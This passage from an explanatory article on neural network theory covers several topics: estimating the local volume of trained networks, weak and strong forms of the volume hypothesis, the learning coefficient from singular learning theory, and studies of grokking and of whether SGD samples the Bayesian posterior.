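3. Integrate the density of starting weights along this line, with a factor that accounts for the greater volume at greater distances.
4. Repeat for 100 to 3,000 directions and average the results.

For ordinary volume in d dimensions, this reduces to

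volume = (volume of the unit ball) × average of r(u)^d

The exponent d makes the average hard to estimate from a sample. With a million weights, a direction in which the neighbourhood extends 1% further contributes about 10^4,321 times as much to the average. A few rare directions therefore dominate the true average, and a sample of 100 will almost certainly miss them.

For example, suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 0.1 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius 0.316, the geometric mean of those radii. But almost every random direction mixes long and short axes and reaches the edge at a distance of about 0.14. With a million weights, an estimate based on these distances would be about 350,000 orders of magnitude too small.

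To reduce this error, Scherlis and Belrose sample the flatter directions more often. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P of determinant 1, which stretches it towards directions where the outputs change slowly. They then average (r(v)/|v|)^d, where v = Pu and r(v) is the distance to the edge along v. Dividing by |v| corrects for the uneven sampling. With the right P, every direction in the ellipsoid example would give the exact volume.

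For large networks, they build P from the running averages of squared gradients that Adam already stores for each weight. They can tell whether a choice of P helps by checking whether it raises the estimate. A larger estimate is almost always better because, by Markov's inequality, the chance that the estimate exceeds the true volume by a factor of 10^m is at most 10^−m. They were surprised that, on their smallest network, the full matrix of second derivatives barely improved the estimate, while its diagonal alone improved it a lot.

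### One in 10^360,000,000

Scherlis and Belrose applied the method to a digit classifier with 4,810 parameters, a 3.4-million-parameter ConvNeXt image network trained on CIFAR-10, and Pythia 31M, a small language model. They estimate that a random initialisation has about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in the neighbourhood of the trained Pythia model.

That is about 12 powers of ten per weight. Some of this comes from the neighbourhood's narrowness and some from its location. If training moves a weight to five standard deviations from zero, it ends up where the density of starting weights is about 270,000 times lower than at the centre. Two equally wide neighbourhoods can therefore have very different local volumes if one network has larger weights.

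To compare good and bad solutions, they trained a second, "poisoned" ConvNeXt network with an extra loss term that encouraged mistakes on a separate set of images. It still reached a low training loss but generalised worse. Its local volume was also smaller, even when they measured outputs only on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike. This supports the idea that networks which generalise badly occupy less volume, although ordinary training would not have produced the poisoned network.

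A larger volume goes with better generalisation only among networks that fit the training data about equally well. The local volumes of Pythia and ConvNeXt both fell during training, because a network that has learned more is more sensitive to changes in its weights. For much of training, the poisoned network had a larger volume than the other network, because the extra loss term slowed its learning. Its volume became the smaller of the two only after about 30,000 steps, when its errors on new images began to grow.

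### Strong and weak versions of the volume hypothesis

The strongest form of the volume hypothesis is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, because gradient descent gives the wrong distribution even around a single minimum. Suppose the starting weights have variance 1, and the loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. In a direction of curvature h, gradient descent multiplies the variance by e^(−2ht) after time t. At t = 5, the variance is about 20,000 times larger in the flat direction than in the steep one, while in the posterior this ratio cannot exceed 100.

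A weaker version is that training reaches different basins in proportion to the prior probability of the neighbourhoods that contain them, however it distributes weights within each basin.

The other weak version compares two regions, A and B, that both have low training loss. The probability that training ends in a region is its prior probability multiplied by the average factor by which training has raised or lowered the density there. This gives

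log [P(A)/P(B)] = log (volume ratio) + log (density ratio)

The strong hypothesis requires the density ratio to be 1 when the two regions have the same loss, while the weak version requires only that the volume term be larger than the density term. Suppose that A has 10^1,000 times the volume of B, but training raises the density 10^900 times more in B. Training then ends in A 10^100 times as often as in B, as the weak version predicts, but the posterior odds overstate this ratio by 900 orders of magnitude. The weak version could therefore explain why networks generalise even if posterior samples are a poor substitute for trained networks.

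### The learning coefficient

Local volume depends on the cutoff. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, instead asks how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance becomes stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is at most ε above it. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The constants c and m also depend on the minimum.

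For the loss w², w² ≤ ε means w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), so the volume is 2ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. For w⁴, the limits are ±ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. Dividing ε by 10,000 shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 but the second by a factor of only 10.

| Loss | Volume with loss at most ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| a² + b² | πε | 1 |
| (ab)², with a and b between −1 and 1 | 4ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | 1/2 |

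An ordinary quadratic minimum in d dimensions has a learning coefficient λ of d/2, so λ can be read as half the effective number of weights. The last row shows a two-layer linear network with a target output of zero. Its loss vanishes whenever either weight is zero, which halves λ compared with an ordinary minimum in two weights.

For N training examples, mean training loss L and learning coefficient λ, a basin's share of the posterior at T = 1 is roughly proportional to e^(−NL) N^(−λ). If two basins have equal loss and their learning coefficients differ by 10, the simpler basin, which has the smaller λ, is about 10^40 times as probable at N = 10,000, ignoring constant factors. If the simpler basin's loss is 0.01 higher, the other basin becomes more probable once N exceeds about 9,100.

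The posterior can therefore switch abruptly from one kind of solution to another as the amount of data grows. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) examines whether the switches seen during training correspond to switches in the posterior. In one small model, every known switch during training lowered the loss and raised the learning coefficient. If the constant factors don't matter, the posterior should make each of these switches at some amount of data. Even so, training and the posterior could give the solutions different probabilities.

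The learning coefficient also does not include the constant c. The losses w² and 100w² have the same λ, but the second has a tenth of the volume at any tolerance. If the same difference occurs in each of a million directions, the volumes differ by a factor of 10^1,000,000, but the learning coefficients are still equal.

Scherlis and Belrose found that volume grew roughly as the cutoff to the power d/2, as though every minimum were quadratic. Learning coefficients estimated by other methods are well below d/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference comes from using the KL divergence or the Gaussian prior. Their method could also produce this result by itself. A finite sample of directions would almost never include a completely flat one, and along any fixed direction with some curvature, the distance to the edge grows as the square root of a small cutoff. Raising that distance to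 the power d gives a volume that grows as the cutoff to the power d/2.

### Testing local samplers against known answers

Researchers usually estimate the learning coefficient with a short Markov chain. The chain samples the posterior near the trained weights, held there by a Gaussian prior centred on them. The estimate is

λ ≈ (average total loss of the samples − total loss at the trained weights) / T

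The average loss at temperature T is T/2 for w² and T/4 for w⁴, so the formula gives the right exponents. The standard choice for networks is T = log N.

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested this on deep linear networks, which multiply several matrices together without activation functions. Theorists have calculated the exact learning coefficients of these networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland generated weights that solve a regression task exactly, started a chain at each solution and compared the estimated learning coefficient with the true value. They tested five samplers, all of which use minibatch gradients and accept every move.

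Each sampler's estimates could be right on average at some step size. But many runs of plain SGLD diverged at the step sizes that gave the best average. Two versions that scale each weight's step by its recent gradients, as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do, worked over a wider range of step sizes. This advantage was clear in networks with about 1 million to 100 million parameters, but less clear in those with 100,000.

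Those tests used the most degenerate solutions, which have the lowest learning coefficients. Less degenerate solutions were harder to analyse, so the tests on them used networks with at most about 10,000 parameters. In these tests, the RMSProp and Adam versions consistently overestimated the learning coefficient, while SGLD was accurate. At the most degenerate solutions in networks of the same size, SGLD underestimated it. Such errors could distort a comparison between two solutions even if the same sampler measured both.

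The benchmark supports using short chains to measure the shape of a region. It doesn't test whether a sampler can find that region, because every chain started at an exact solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland could also see which step size gave the right answer, which isn't possible for an ordinary network. For a small language model, they could check only whether the estimates were stable.

### Grokking as a move between basins

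In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use the learning coefficient to explain grokking. They propose that training first reaches a memorising basin with a high learning coefficient and later moves to a generalising basin with a lower one. The generalising basin has more posterior probability, but the theory doesn't predict when SGD will move there.

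In one experiment, networks with one hidden layer were trained to add numbers modulo 53, using 1,024 hidden units that square their inputs. Across 100 random starts, the estimated learning coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples improved. Although the estimate used only training data, it picked up a change that barely showed in training accuracy.

Their formulas support this account less well than their measurements do. For p possible numbers and K hidden units, the learning coefficient is at most pK/2 for the memorising solution and typically K(3p − 1)/2 for the generalising one. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, these are 27,136 and 80,896, so the generalising solution has the larger value, the reverse of what the account requires. The two values are hard to compare, however, because the formula for memorisation treats the hidden weights as frozen and counts only the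 output weights. Cullen and colleagues note that the generalising value would be lower if the trained network used fewer distinct hidden units, but they also found that the final learning coefficient kept growing in proportion to K.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) got a different result when they measured volume directly. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, they trained a similar network on arithmetic modulo 97. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the volume around its weights steadily shrank, even though its training loss barely changed and its test accuracy rose sharply.

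The learning coefficient can fall while the volume shrinks. At a tolerance of 0.01, the interval of allowed weights has length 0.2 for the loss w² but only 0.02 for 1,000,000w⁴, even though the quartic loss has the lower learning coefficient. The quartic loss has the longer interval only at tolerances below 0.000001. Fan and colleagues' result is also compatible with the Wang-Landau study that described grokking as glass relaxation, in which generalising networks filled the most volume overall. That study counted all the networks with a given loss and accuracy, and many small regions can add up to a large volume.

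### Does SGD go where the volume is?

Mingard and colleagues expect training to reach a function from far more starting points if the weights that produce it fill far more space. But a minimum can have a large volume and still be hard for SGD to stay in. *The Impact of Local Geometry and Batch Size on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points to experiments in which SGD avoided minima that were sharp in only a small fraction of directions. Suppose two minima are identical except that the second has 100 times the curvature of the first in ten directions. The second's volume is 10^10 times smaller, which is a small difference when volumes vary by thousands of orders of magnitude. But if its curvature in those ten directions exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, gradient descent cannot settle there.

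Fan and colleagues compared the volumes around networks trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data. On MNIST, training on 60 images gave 67.5% test accuracy, and training on all 60,000 gave 97.7%. Both kinds of network fit the 60 images, but the volume within which the loss on those images stayed below 0.1 was far larger around the less accurate networks. This fits the claim that SGD goes to large regions, and would explain why training on 60 images never produces the better network. But it also shows that networks in larger regions can generalise worse.

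The pattern held for image datasets of every size that Fan and colleagues tried. But for intertwined spirals and modular arithmetic, the networks that SGD found sometimes had less volume around them than networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many small regions of the kind that SGD finds. If each is 10^100 times smaller than a better region, 10^101 of them would still have more total volume than that region. Measuring one neighbourhood at a time cannot test this, so these cases neither confirm nor refute the volume hypothesis.

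In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to calculate how far SGD should depart from the posterior. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the local learning coefficient affects how easily the weights can move. In this model, SGD settles into something like the posterior, but with a temperature that varies across weight space. SGD finds some solutions more often than their posterior probability would predict because it can't easily reach the others.

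To test the model, they trained many small networks to separate two crescents of points, approximated the posterior with SGLD, and sorted the solutions into clusters. One cluster was more common among the SGD solutions than in the posterior. After they corrected for accessibility, the two distributions almost coincided, with a KL divergence of 0.009. But the correction has an adjustable length scale, which they chose based on how well the theory matched the SGD results, so the close match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be. The theory also assumes that SGD approaches a steady state, and it doesn't cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

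Scherlis and Belrose propose a more direct test that measures the volume around the starting weights instead of the final ones. One would train from a starting point, then find how far that point can move before training leads to different behaviour. The resulting volume would estimate the probability that training produces the original behaviour, at least from nearby starting points, and could be compared with the local volume of the trained network.
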